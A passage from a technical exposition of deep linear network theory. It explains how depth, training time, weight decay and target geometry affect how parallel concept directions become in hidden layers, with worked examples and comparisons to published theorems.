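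A shallow network with a terminal score of 0.70 can therefore still look almost perfectly abstract after long training, if its starting scale is small enough. For any fixed starting scale, α eventually goes to α∞. But if the training time is fixed and the starting scale shrinks to zero, α tends to a value below 1, which is closer to 1 for longer training times. In the example, that value is already above 0.9999 at 10 units. This makes it harder to measure an effect of depth. If a shallow and a deep network both stop near their peaks, they will both score close to 1. If only one network's score has started to fall, the difference between their scores partly reflects when training stopped.

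### The same pattern without the optimal readout

Given the 12-seed test, the peak may be a product of the optimal-readout assumption. The learning curves of Saxe and colleagues help check this because they describe ordinary gradient descent, with both matrices learning at the same rate and no penalty. They assume small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, so every mode has the same strength in the input kernel and ν_X = 1.

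The background section followed two patterns of strength 3 and 1, both starting at 0.001. Suppose the stronger pattern is the signal and the weaker one is the interaction. At time 2, the network has learnt 98% of the signal and 5% of the interaction. Each pattern's squared length in the hidden layer equals its current strength in the whole map, so ν is about 0.018 and α is about 0.97. When training finishes, ν is 1/3 and α is 0.5. The score overshoots its final value here too, so a peak can occur without an optimal readout, although the 12-seed test casts doubt on the exact shape of the early curve.

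The score also stays near 1 for a long time in this network. Saxe and colleagues show that learning a pattern of strength s from a small starting strength ε takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so the gap between learning the signal and learning the interaction also grows as log(1/ε). This network settles at its final score once it has learnt the interaction, whereas the network with a penalty on the readout drifts towards its final score ever more slowly.

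The terminal law also holds under ordinary gradient descent, at least for small starting weights. In the tiny network for one mode, if w and r both learn this way from tiny starting values, they stay nearly equal. Learning stops when the output matches the target, wr√x = √y, so w² = √(y/x). The hidden strength is then λ = w²x = √(xy), and the interaction ratio is again √(ν_Xν_Y). With large starting weights, w and r may end up unequal, and the final score can depend on their starting values.

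Engineers often use weight decay, which penalizes all the weights equally, and this changes the result. If the loss for one mode is half the squared error plus (μ/2)(w² + r²), then for a given product p = wr, the penalty is smallest when w and r are equal, where it is μp. Minimizing ½(p√x − √y)² + μp gives a hidden strength of λ = xp = √(xy) − μ. The penalty therefore subtracts μ from the hidden strength of every mode and removes any mode for which √(xy) is smaller than μ.

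This subtraction removes a larger fraction of the weaker mode. If √(xy) is 1 for the signal and 0.177 for the interaction, a penalty of μ = 0.1 leaves strengths of 0.9 and 0.077, and α rises from 0.70 to 0.84. At μ = 0.2 the interaction disappears and α is 1, but the output no longer contains the interaction part of the targets. An experiment on depth should therefore hold the effect of weight decay constant, and using the same setting for every network may not be enough to do that.

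Saxe and colleagues also extend their learning curves to several hidden layers. But they study how depth affects how fast networks learn each pattern, not whether a concept's direction stays the same across contexts.

### Two theorems that end at a score of 1

Jiang and colleagues and Wang, Johnston and Fusi both prove that concept directions become perfectly parallel in tasks whose targets contain no interaction. Their theorems are compatible with a terminal score of 0.70 because they cover only such tasks.

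Jiang and colleagues give every word and every context its own adjustable vector. They then isolate one part of language-model training, in which the context reveals a single concept, such as gender, and leaves all others open. Let f₁ and f₀ be the vectors of the two contexts, one for each value of the concept. For each combination c of the other concepts, let Δ_c be the difference between the vectors of two words that differ only in gender. The loss is the sum over all combinations of

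exp(−Δ_c · f₁) + exp(Δ_c · f₀)

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of f₁ to Δ_c and subtracts a positive multiple of f₀. The exponentials approach zero only if Δ_c keeps growing, so its starting value matters less and less. If f₁ and f₀ are fixed and different, every Δ_c turns towards the one direction that separates them by the widest margin, and the cosine between any two Δ_c goes to 1. The same conclusion holds, by a second theorem, when f₁ and f₀ are also trained, provided that all the vectors start perpendicular and equal in length.

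The same f₁ and f₀ appear for every combination c, so nothing in this loss makes the gender direction differ between royalty and commoners. This resembles the case ν_Y = 0 in the linear theory. In the paper's simulations of the wider task, with three to seven concepts and every possible context, the average cosine between word differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997. The model has a table of vectors where a real language model has layers, so the theorem cannot show whether depth matters.

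*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2026) works out which weights minimize the loss instead of following the training that might lead to them. The main network has one hidden layer of units that replace negative values with zero, and small penalties on both weight matrices. The targets are exactly the concept labels, written as 1 and −1, and every class has the same number of examples. The inputs must be either uncorrelated between classes or more strongly aligned with the labels than uncorrelated inputs are.

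If the hidden layer has at least two units per concept, every set of weights that achieves the lowest possible loss has a parallelism score of 1. To calculate this score, the authors average the cosine over all pairs of contexts and all concepts, without searching for the best pairing as Bernardi and colleagues did. They prove similar results for several other kinds of unit, including linear ones, as the hidden layer becomes very wide. In their simulations, gradient descent also reached a score close to 1.

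The theorem and the linear theory give the same result where both apply, since labels for separate concepts have ν_Y = 0. But the theorem doesn't cover training time or the score of a network whose training stops before it reaches the minimum. Its condition on the inputs also matters for nonlinear units. Wang and colleagues report that parts of the input unrelated to the labels can compete with the relevant parts in shaping the hidden layer, whereas a linear network uses only the relevant parts.

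Wang and colleagues also consider deeper networks with uncorrelated inputs. They construct a solution in which every hidden layer has a score of 1, and show that any small change to it raises the loss. They do not prove that it is the best solution or that training finds it. Either way, extra layers cannot raise the score on this task, because one hidden layer already reaches 1. In a fully trained linear network, extra layers can raise the score only if both the inputs and the targets contain some interaction.

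## How adding layers changes the result

With one hidden layer, the layer's interaction ratio after training is halfway between those of the inputs and the targets on a logarithmic scale. Yang and colleagues show that with L hidden layers, the last layer's ratio ends up L/(L + 1) of the way from the inputs' ratio to the targets' on the same scale. That is two thirds of the way with two hidden layers and eight ninths with eight. The result still assumes the optimal readout and symmetric kernels of the previous section. It also assumes that the hidden layers are balanced, meaning that they all amplify a given mode by the same factor.

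### The growth equation for a deeper network

As before, the derivation is easiest if we treat one mode as a tiny network of its own. The input is √x, and hidden layer j multiplies it by a gain g_j. The mode's strength in the last hidden layer is the square of the activity there:

λ = x · g₁² · g₂² ⋯ g_L²

With the readout at its optimum, the remaining loss for this mode is y / (2(1 + γλ)), where y is the mode's strength in the targets. Raising λ by a small amount lowers the loss by γy / (2(1 + γλ)²) times that amount, and raising g_j by a small amount raises λ by 2λ/g_j times that amount. Gradient descent moves each gain at a speed equal to the product of these two factors:

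dg_j/dt = γyλ / (g_j(1 + γλ)²)

All L gains contribute to the growth of λ. Each contributes 2λ/g_j times its own speed, so the total is

dλ/dt = 2γyλ² / (1 + γλ)² · (1/g₁² + ⋯ + 1/g_L²)

If the layers are balanced, every g_j² equals (λ/x)^(1/L), and the sum in brackets is L(x/λ)^(1/L). The growth equation becomes

dλ/dt = 2Lγ · y · x^(1/L) · λ^(2 − 1/L) / (1 + γλ)²

For L = 1 this is the equation of the previous section.

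The speed is proportional to the target strength y at every depth, but it depends on the input strength x only through its L-th root. A mode that is weak in the inputs needs larger gains to reach a given strength, and the same change to a larger gain increases the strength by a smaller proportion. With one hidden layer, a single gain has to make up the whole shortfall in input strength, while with eight, each gain makes up only a small part of it.

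In the preprint's main example for depth, ν_X is 0.70 and ν_Y is 0.10. At equal hidden strength, the inputs therefore slow the interaction mode relative to the signal mode by 30% with one hidden layer, 4% with eight, and 1% with forty. The targets slow it by 90% at every depth.

Late in training, γλ is large and the equation simplifies to dλ/dt ≈ 2L · y · x^(1/L) · λ^(−1/L) / γ. Its solution is

λ^((L+1)/L) ≈ 2(L + 1) · y · x^(1/L) · t / γ

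Raising both sides to the power L/(L + 1) gives a strength proportional to x^(1/(L+1)) · y^(L/(L+1)). The remaining factors are the same for every mode. They cancel when we divide the interaction strength by the signal strength, which leaves

ν_final = ν_X^(1/(L+1)) · ν_Y^(L/(L+1))

With one hidden layer, this is the geometric mean from the previous section. As L grows, the exponent on ν_X goes to zero and the exponent on ν_Y goes to one.

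### Equal steps from layer to layer

Balance also determines what happens in the earlier layers. If g is a mode's gain in every layer, its strength at layer ℓ is x·g^(2ℓ). Dividing the interaction by the signal gives

ν_ℓ = ν_X · (g_SC² / g_S²)^ℓ

Each layer multiplies the interaction ratio ν by the same number, so log ν changes by the same amount at each layer. This is true throughout training. The ratios in the inputs and the last hidden layer are therefore enough to calculate the ratio in every layer between them.

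At the end of training, the L hidden layers together cover L/(L + 1) of the logarithmic distance from ν_X to ν_Y, so each of them covers 1/(L + 1) of it:

ν_ℓ = ν_X^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · ν_Y^(ℓ/(L+1))

The abstraction score itself does not rise in equal steps, because α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν) is not a logarithm. But the function arctanh, the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent, converts one into the other:

arctanh α = ½ ln((1 + α)/(1 − α)) = ½ ln(1/ν)

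On this scale, the scores of the inputs, hidden layers and targets lie on a straight line when plotted against ℓ. The scale stretches the range near 1, so the distance from 0 to 0.1 is 0.10, while the distance from 0.8 to 0.9 is 0.37. Equal steps on this scale therefore raise α by less as it approaches 1.

With four hidden layers and the ratios 0.70 and 0.10, the score is 0.18 for the inputs, 0.36, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.74 for the hidden layers, and 0.82 for the targets. On the arctanh scale, each score is 0.195 higher than the one before.

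The formula depends on a layer's relative depth, ℓ/(L + 1), so the only hidden layer of the shallowest network has the same score as the second of three hidden layers or the fourth of seven. Csordás, Manning and Potts found a similar match by relative depth between two Qwen models.

Adding layers therefore lowers the score of a layer at any fixed position, counting from the input. The first hidden layer scores 0.58 in a network with one hidden layer, 0.36 with four and 0.28 with eight. A researcher who compared only the first hidden layer across these networks would conclude that depth makes concept directions less consistent, even though the last hidden layer's score rises with each increase in depth.

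*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) similarly finds that in trained deep linear networks, the variation among examples of the same class shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves a related result for classes of equal size and targets that have one number per class. It shows that the spread of examples around their class averages, relative to the distance between those averages, falls by at least a constant factor per layer.

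The growth equation may explain this. Such targets don't vary within a class, so y = 0 for a mode of within-class variation, and the mode never grows. If the network is balanced, this mode's gain stays at its small starting value in every layer, while the gains of the modes present in the targets increase.

These results support the idea of equal logarithmic steps, but they don't measure the angle between concept directions. With four classes and one target number per class, the target code has an abstraction score of 0. A network could separate the four classes better at every layer while its two shape arrows turned towards a right angle.

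### A shorter route to the same law

Yang and colleagues derive the law by tracking how each mode grows over time. The law also follows from a simpler argument about a fully trained network with no penalty on the readout.

A network with L hidden layers has L + 1 weight layers, counting the readout. If it fits the targets exactly, these layers together turn a mode of strength x into one of strength y. If all L + 1 of them are balanced, each multiplies the strength by the same factor, which has to be

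(y/x)^(1/(L+1))

After ℓ layers, the strength is x^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · y^(ℓ/(L+1)). Dividing the interaction by the signal gives the layer-by-layer law again, and setting ℓ = L gives the ratio for the last hidden layer.

By this argument, the last hidden layer is always one step short of the targets, because the readout is one of the L + 1 layers and takes one of the L + 1 equal steps.

The same calculation applies to the background section's example, which has two patterns of strength 3 and 1. Those strengths are amplifications in the whole map, and the strengths in the target kernel are their squares, 9 and 1. So ν_X = 1 and ν_Y = 1/9. The final score rises from 0.5 with one hidden layer to 0.62 with two, and approaches 0.8 as more are added.

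Ordinary gradient descent can produce such a network. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, give the learning curve of a pattern in a deeper linear network whose weights start out aligned with the data. With L hidden layers, the amplification u of a pattern obeys

τ du/dt = (L + 1) · u^(2 − 2/(L+1)) · (s − u)

and stops changing when it reaches the value s that the data require. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, covers the other condition. If a linear network starts exactly balanced, all its layers have identical singular values throughout training. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its patterns.

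This result depends on the balance assumption, because fitting the targets does not determine how the layers divide the amplification. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) notes that a deep linear network has infinitely many optimal settings of its weights. In one, the hidden layers pass the input on unchanged and the readout does all the amplification, so every hidden layer has the same score as the inputs. In another, the first layer does all the amplification, so every hidden layer has the same score as the targets. In both cases, adding layers does not change the score of the last hidden layer.

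The two derivations make different assumptions about the readout. With a penalty on the readout, the hidden activity keeps growing while the readout shrinks, so the readout is not balanced with the hidden layers. Late in training, however, the squared gain of each hidden layer and the squared readout weight both equal (y/x)^(1/(L+1)) times a factor that is the same for every mode. This factor is different for the readout than for the hidden layers, but common factors don't affect ν, so both kinds of network end with the same abstraction scores.

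### Diminishing returns

With ν_X = 0.70 and ν_Y = 0.10, the ratio in the last hidden layer is 0.10 · 7^(1/(L+1)), where 7 is ν_X/ν_Y. The first row of the table gives the inputs for comparison.

| Hidden layers (L) | Final interaction ratio | Final α in the last hidden layer | Distance left to the targets on the arctanh scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (inputs) | 0.700 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
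| 2 | 0.191 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.105 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| targets | 0.100 | 0.82 | 0 |

With L hidden layers, the remaining distance is 0.97/(L + 1), so halving it requires doubling L + 1, by going from 1 hidden layer to 3, then to 7, then to 15. Adding one more hidden layer closes 1/((L + 1)(L + 2)) of the original distance. The second hidden layer raises the score by about 0.10, but the ninth raises it by only 0.004. Getting within 0.01 of the targets takes 32 hidden layers.

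Most of the benefit in this example comes from the first hidden layer, which raises the score from 0.18 to 0.58. The next 39 hidden layers together add 0.23.

The extra layers can still matter to someone who uses the directions. For the well-separated classes in the earlier probe example, going from one hidden layer to eight would halve the error on blue objects to about 6%, if the classes stay equally separated relative to their scatter. Going to 40 layers would reduce the error only to about 5%.

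The law applies to each concept separately. Colour is slightly weaker than shape in the preprint's example, so its ratios are 0.78 in the inputs and 0.13 in the targets. Its final score rises from 0.51 with one hidden layer to 0.72 with eight, and its limit is 0.76, compared with 0.82 for shape.

In a fully trained linear network, adding depth moves the geometry of the last hidden layer towards that of the targets, but not past it. The scores rise with depth here because the targets are more abstract than the inputs, not because the growth equation inherently favours parallel arrows. If the targets are less abstract than the inputs, the same formula makes the scores fall with depth.

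### The simulations

Yang and colleagues checked both laws by training simulated linear networks. To test the effect of depth, they used every depth from 1 to 40 hidden layers, with ratios of 0.70 and 0.10. The last hidden layer's score rose with each added layer and levelled off near the targets' score.

One experiment tracked every layer of a deep network during training to test the effect of layer position. The network had six hidden layers according to the figure caption and eight according to the appendix, but this discrepancy makes little difference to the result. The inputs scored 0.38 and the targets 0.75, so the law predicts a final score of 0.71 for six hidden layers and 0.72 for eight.

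The last hidden layer of this network started with more interaction than signal, with a score of about −0.29. The scores therefore fell from layer to layer early in training and rose later. The layer-by-layer law allows both patterns because it fixes only how the scores are spaced between the inputs and the last hidden layer. Yang and colleagues computed the predicted curves for the layers in between from the last layer's simulated score at the same point in training, so this comparison tests the spacing but not the last layer's score.

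These simulations use the simplified loss with an optimal readout, and the layer-by-layer test also starts from weights chosen to be balanced and aligned with the modes. The simulations are a good check on the algebra, but they are not evidence that networks trained in the usual way are balanced.

### Endpoints and training budgets

The theorem about depth compares the scores' limits as training time goes to infinity. The comparison may be quite different when a shallow and a deep network are trained for the same finite time.

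The growth equation has an exact solution that shows how different. For L > 1, write a for γλ and define

G(a) = L/(L+1) · a^(1 + 1/L) + 2L · a^(1/L) − L/(L−1) · a^(−1 + 1/L)

This quantity increases at the constant rate 2L · γ^(1/L) · x^(1/L) · y. The last term dominates while the mode is very small. The time a mode takes to emerge from a small starting strength λ₀ grows as log(1/λ₀) with one hidden layer, and far faster, as (1/λ₀)^(7/8), with eight.

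Suppose a network with one hidden layer and a network with eight both learn the example with ratios 0.70 and 0.10. Let γ be 1, and let the signal have strength 1 in the inputs and the targets. In both networks, the last hidden layer starts with a signal strength of 0.001 and the interaction ratio of the inputs. The time unit is the one from the previous section, in which a tiny signal in the shallow network grows by a factor of e. Solving the equation numerically gives these scores for the last hidden layer:

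| Training time, in units | α with one hidden layer | α with eight hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| no limit | 0.58 | 0.78 |

At 20 units, the shallow network looks far more abstract because the deep one has learnt less than 1% of the signal. At 200 units, the shallow network has learnt two thirds of the interaction and its score has started to fall, whereas the deep network has learnt the signal and almost none of the interaction. The deep network's score is then well above that of the targets, and it stays there at 2,000 units. The rule that depth cannot raise a network's score above that of its targets therefore holds only once training has converged.

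In the theory with an optimal readout, the deep network still scores higher than the shallow one when each stops training after learning the same amount, instead of after the same time. If training stops when the output contains 90% of the interaction in the targets, the shallow network scores 0.65 and the deep one scores 0.99. By then, the deep network's signal has been growing for a long time and is about 300 times as strong as its interaction.

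Stopping at equal error works much better without the penalty, when all L + 1 weight layers are balanced and learn together. Each mode then stops growing once the network has learnt it. If the output contains all of the signal and 90% of the interaction, the scores are 0.62 and 0.81, close to the final values of 0.58 and 0.78. So whether stopping at equal error gives a fair comparison depends on how the readout learns.

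Depth also changes how easily a network learns its patterns one at a time. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, prove that shallow linear models do this only if their starting weights are exponentially small. Deeper models need only polynomially small weights, which is a much weaker requirement. So at ordinary starting scales, a deep network is more likely than a shallow one to go through a phase where it has learnt the signal but not the interaction. An experiment that stopped during this phase would exaggerate the lasting benefit of depth.

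*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) simulates this kind of learning in a linear network of depth 6. The network learnt five patterns, from strongest to weakest, with plateaus in the training loss. The order was the same under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random sample of the data, but the patterns took longer to appear. If the interaction is one of the weaker patterns, training of a fixed length may end before the network learns it.

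Random starting weights add a further delay, which the growth equation leaves out because it assumes that the weights already line up with the modes. Lampinen and Ganguli found that this alignment takes substantially longer in deeper networks. In their simulations of these networks, the alignment was complete only around when the pattern's strength rose.

The starting scale can matter even more. In the table, both networks start with the same signal strength in the last hidden layer, so each of the deep network's eight layers initially multiplies the signal by about 0.42. If each layer multiplied it by 0.001 instead, as the shallow network's single layer does, the starting strength would be 10^(−24), and the deep network would need about 10^20 units of time to learn half of the signal.

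Deep linear networks need not learn slowly if their starting weights are suitable. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers, counting input and output, on images of handwritten digits. They started every network with the same small overall strength in its map from input to output, and looked for the best step size at each depth. Their theory predicts that the best step size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth and that, with this step size, the learning time approaches a finite limit as layers are added. Because the step sizes differ, the same number of training steps covers different amounts of time in the growth equation. A direct test of the theorem would have to follow each network's score until it stops changing.

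## When the training targets make depth help or hurt

Depth raised the score in the main example because the targets were more abstract than the inputs. If the two ratios are swapped, so that ν_X is 0.10 and ν_Y is 0.70, the inputs score 0.82 and the targets 0.18, and depth lowers the score. The depth law then gives the last hidden layer a final score of 0.58 with one hidden layer, 0.46 with two and 0.28 with eight. For the well-separated classes in the probe example, going from one hidden layer to eight would raise the error on blue objects from 12% to 29%.

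With one hidden layer, the final score is 0.58 in both the original and the reversed example, because a geometric mean weights inputs and targets equally. An engineer therefore can't tell from a trained shallow network's score whether more layers will help. That depends on whether α_Y is greater than α_X. If the two are equal, depth makes no difference to the final score.

### A similar condition that predicts something else

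Yang and colleagues use another condition for the early peak in the score, namely that α_X + α_Y is positive. It is equivalent to ν_Xν_Y < 1, because

α_X + α_Y = 2(1 − ν_Xν_Y) / ((1 + ν_X)(1 + ν_Y))

They call such data signal-dominant and consider the condition mild for ordinary supervised learning. But it only determines whether the signal outgrows the interaction early in training. It says nothing about which way extra layers move the final score, as these four cases show:

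| ν_X | ν_Y | α_X | α_Y | Sum positive? | Final α, 1 hidden layer | Final α, 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.82 | yes | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.18 | yes | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2 | −0.82 | −0.33 | no | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 0.18 | −0.60 | no | −0.25 | −0.53 |

Yang and colleagues' proof of the peak covers only networks with one hidden layer and scores that start below their final value. The growth equation suggests that the early rise is more general. While a mode is small, its relative growth rate is proportional to y · x^(1/L) · λ^(1 − 1/L). If the last hidden layer starts as a small scaled copy of the inputs, λ is proportional to x, so the rate is proportional to xy at every depth. The score therefore rises at first whenever ν_Xν_Y < 1, even if it ends lower than it began.

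This can make an experiment show the opposite of depth's eventual effect. In the reversed example, with the starting strength and time units from the previous section's table of training times, the network with one hidden layer scores 0.84 at 200 units and the network with eight scores 1.00. At 2,000 units the scores are 0.62 and 0.48, and at 20,000 they are 0.59 and 0.30. A researcher who stopped at 200 units would conclude that depth helps, although by 20,000 units the deeper network scores about half as much as the shallower one.

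### Working out the score of the targets

The value of α_Y follows from r_S and r_SC, which are computed from the target's average over each of the four classes. The table gives α_Y for several kinds of target, with ν_X = 0.70 throughout.

| What the target contains | ν_Y | α_Y | Final α, 1 hidden layer | Final α, 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape and colour, each written as 1 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
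| one number per class, each 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| all six of these numbers | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| the exclusive-or grouping only | infinite | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| colour only | undefined | undefined | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The third row depends on how the engineer encodes and weights the labels, so two engineers can get different target geometries from the same labels. Writing the four class numbers as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 quadruples their strength, which raises ν_Y to 0.5 and lowers α_Y to 0.33. Giving errors on these numbers four times the weight in the loss has the same effect.

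With separate labels for shape and colour, the final score is 1 at any depth, but depth affects how fast the network reaches it. The interaction mode has no target, so it stays at its starting strength while the signal grows. Late in training, the signal grows as the square root of time with one hidden layer and as time to the power 8/9 with eight, so the interaction becomes small relative to the signal sooner in the deeper network.

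That growth depends on the penalty on the readout. Without the penalty, the signal stops growing under ordinary gradient descent once the network has learnt it. Suppose the readout starts at zero, the signal has strength 1 in the inputs and the targets, and a single hidden layer starts with a signal of 0.1 and an interaction of 0.07. The interaction never changes, and the score stops at about 0.88. If the layer's signal and interaction both start a hundred times smaller, the score reaches 0.999. The score therefore approaches 1 as the starting weights shrink towards zero, and can reach 1 if the network has some way to remove the leftover interaction.

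### Exclusive-or targets and missing concepts

The last two rows of the table follow from the growth equation. Suppose the network's only task is to separate red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. The signal mode has y = 0 and never grows, while the interaction mode does grow, so ν goes to infinity and α goes to −1. "Square minus circle" then points in opposite directions for red and blue objects. A linear network can learn this task only because the inputs in the example already contain some interaction.

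The reversal happens early in training. With one hidden layer and a starting signal of 0.001, the score falls from 0.18 to zero within about half a unit of time and drops below −0.9 after about 5 units. By then the output contains only 2% of the target. A researcher could find a strongly reversed shape direction in a network that still performs close to chance.

If the network outputs only colour, the signal and interaction modes for shape both have y = 0. Neither mode grows, so their ratio stays at its initial value, and the shape arrows keep the angle they had in the inputs regardless of training time or depth. In a balanced network, weight decay shrinks both modes by the same factor, so it doesn't align the arrows either.

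The shape information is still there, because variation within classes doesn't grow either, so a shape probe can in principle do as well as it did before training. But the colour mode may be a thousand times stronger, and any noise at the hidden layer could hide the shape modes. An experimenter might then measure a score near zero that reflects only the noise.

Colour itself behaves quite differently in the same network. Its signal grows and the interaction doesn't, so its score goes to 1.

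### Ordinary classifiers

Most image classifiers have one target number per class. If the four groups behind a concept's arrows contain different classes, the targets have a score of 0 for that concept. For example, suppose the concept is "animal rather than vehicle", measured once with cats and trucks and once with dogs and cars. The two target arrows have no nonzero entries in common, so they are perpendicular. The same is true with a thousand classes. If the concept varies within every class, as the background might, the targets contain no information about it.

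With such labels, depth pulls the score towards 0, which can raise or lower it depending on the inputs. The score of the raw pixels, α_X, can depend on rather trivial properties of the pictures. Suppose each picture shows one evenly coloured object on a plain background, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1 at each pixel. A square and a circle of the same colour in the same place differ only at certain pixels, where the difference is a multiple of the object's colour minus the background's. So for red and blue objects, α_X is the cosine of the angle between "red minus background" and "blue minus background".

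On a black background, these vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and α_X is 0. On white, they are (0, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 0), and α_X is 0.5. On mid-grey, α_X is −0.33. A fully trained linear classifier with one number per class therefore scores 0 at every depth for pictures on black. On white, its score falls from 0.27 with one hidden layer to 0.06 with eight, and on grey it rises from −0.17 to −0.04. The labels and shapes are the same on all three backgrounds.

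These figures apply to networks trained to minimize squared error. The depth law doesn't cover cross-entropy, which compares predicted probabilities with the correct class and is the usual choice for training classifiers. Yang and colleagues find that networks whose units replace negative values with zero depend less on target geometry. They set ν_Y by hand in their image experiments, using 0.25 to compare depths, so those experiments test the effect of a given target geometry, not which geometries occur in practice.

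### Many tasks at once

An engineer can also train one network on many yes-or-no tasks, with one output for each. Johnston and Fusi (2023) reported that abstract representations emerge in networks trained on multiple tasks. Wang and colleagues say the earlier multi-task work did not establish general conditions for this. Their own theorem covers only tasks with ν_Y = 0.

In the linear theory, the mix of tasks matters more than their number. The four classes can be split evenly in three ways: by shape, by colour and by the exclusive-or grouping. With these tasks as targets, ν_Y for shape is the number of exclusive-or tasks divided by the number of shape tasks. Ten shape tasks and one exclusive-or task give ν_Y = 0.1, and doubling both numbers leaves it at 0.1. Picking many tasks at random from the three splits gives a ν_Y near 1, and the targets are then no more abstract than with one number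 per class.

More tasks can still help in a way that α doesn't measure. A single task with the target s + 3c has an α_Y of 1 but puts shape and colour on one line, with the probe failures shown earlier. Adding a second task with different weights, such as 3s − c, gives the two concepts separate directions, but α_Y can't reflect this improvement because it was already 1.

### Next-word prediction

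Yang and colleagues say that ν_Y can be non-negligible when a language model learns to predict the next word, because each target is a sample from a distribution. They add that such a task can still be signal-dominant if the inputs contain little interaction, but signal dominance concerns the early peak. With little interaction in the inputs, α_X is also more likely to exceed α_Y, and depth is more likely to lower the final score.

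Sampling alone seems unlikely to explain much lasting interaction. Random differences between the sampled words average out within a class, and the noise left in the four class averages adds the same expected amount to the signal strength and the interaction strength. If the true strengths are 1 and 0 and sampling adds 0.1 to each, ν_Y is 0.09. With ten times as many examples, it falls to 0.01. In a very large body of text, most of the interaction must therefore come from the probabilities themselves.

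Language contains such interactions. Suppose the text so far is about one dog or several, in the present or the past, and the next word is "is", "are", "was" or "were". The target has one coordinate per word, so the direction from "is" to "are" is perpendicular to the direction from "was" to "were", and α_Y is 0 for grammatical number. In real text many other words can follow, and some depend on grammatical number but not on tense, which would raise α_Y.

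The geometry also depends on whether one looks at probabilities or at their logarithms. For example, suppose each context word is either R times as frequent near royal words as near common ones, or R times less frequent, with equally many of both kinds. Let gender multiply the frequencies by a further factor that doesn't depend on royalty. Logarithms turn the factors into sums, so the lists of log-frequencies for "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" are identical, and their cosine is 1. For the frequencies relative to chance, without logarithms, the cosine is

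2 / (R + 1/R)

if the gender factors are equally varied in both groups of context words. This is 0.8 for R = 2 and only 0.22 for R = 9.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast in real word vectors, where analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen are clearer with the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio than with the ratio itself. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) had already proved that such analogies hold for vectors built from these logarithms up to explicit error terms, so the parallel directions are approximate even with the logarithm.

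The depth law therefore makes no clear prediction for language models. It assumes squared error on the targets, whereas a language model's readout produces log-probabilities and its training uses cross-entropy. In the example with R = 9, the score for the same text is 1 or 0.22, depending on which quantity is treated as the target. The inputs are easier to describe. If each word has its own input coordinate, any two words are perpendicular and α_X is 0 for a concept that distinguishes single words, so in a linear model depth would help whenever α_Y is above 0.

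Word-embedding models, which give each word one vector and learn only from which words occur near each other, are simple enough to analyse. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier result that these vectors encode the strongest patterns in a table whose entry for words i and j is approximately

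log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. If the vectors have enough dimensions and the table has no negative eigenvalues, their inner products reproduce it. A researcher could then compute α for such a model from word counts alone.

Some concepts have no shared direction in this table. Karkada and colleagues find that how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the interval between them, and prove that the months' vectors must then form a closed loop. A deeper linear network would reproduce this loop more closely, but the steps from one month to the next would still have no common direction, as with the days of the week.

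Measuring the geometry of such targets also requires counts for words other than the ones in question. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the loop remained in vectors of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the time of year and carry the same pattern. Korchinski and colleagues likewise note that analogies persist when the word pairs that define them are missing from the text.

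### What to measure before adding layers

For a linear network with squared error, an engineer needs ν_X and ν_Y for a concept to tell whether depth will help or hurt it, with the targets weighted as they are in the loss. The answer may differ between concepts in the same task. For example, the simulated inputs from the section on measurement have components of length 1 for shape, 0.7 for colour and 0.6 for the interaction. If the target is (s, 0.2c, 0.3sc), going from one hidden layer to eight raises the final score for shape from 0.69 to 0.81 and lowers the score for colour from −0.13 to −0.33.

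The effect of depth depends on the size of the gap between ν_X and ν_Y as well as its sign. With ν_X = 0.3 and ν_Y = 0.2, the targets are more abstract than the inputs, but seven extra layers raise the final score only from 0.61 to 0.65. With few examples, sampling noise can also reverse the order of two similar ratios if one is noisier than the other.

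## The assumption that layers share the work equally

The depth law assumes that all hidden layers amplify a given mode by the same factor, which Yang and colleagues call a mild assumption. If the layers start out balanced in this way, gradient descent keeps them balanced. It may also even out unbalanced layers, depending on whether the weights keep growing and whether training includes a weight penalty or noise.

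### Gradient descent conserves the gaps

In the derivation of the growth equation, the speed of each hidden layer's gain g_j depended on the mode's strength λ in the last hidden layer. If p is the amount by which the loss falls per unit of λ, that speed is

dg_j/dt = 2λp / g_j

Multiplying by 2g_j turns this into the speed of the squared gain:

d(g_j²)/dt = 4λp

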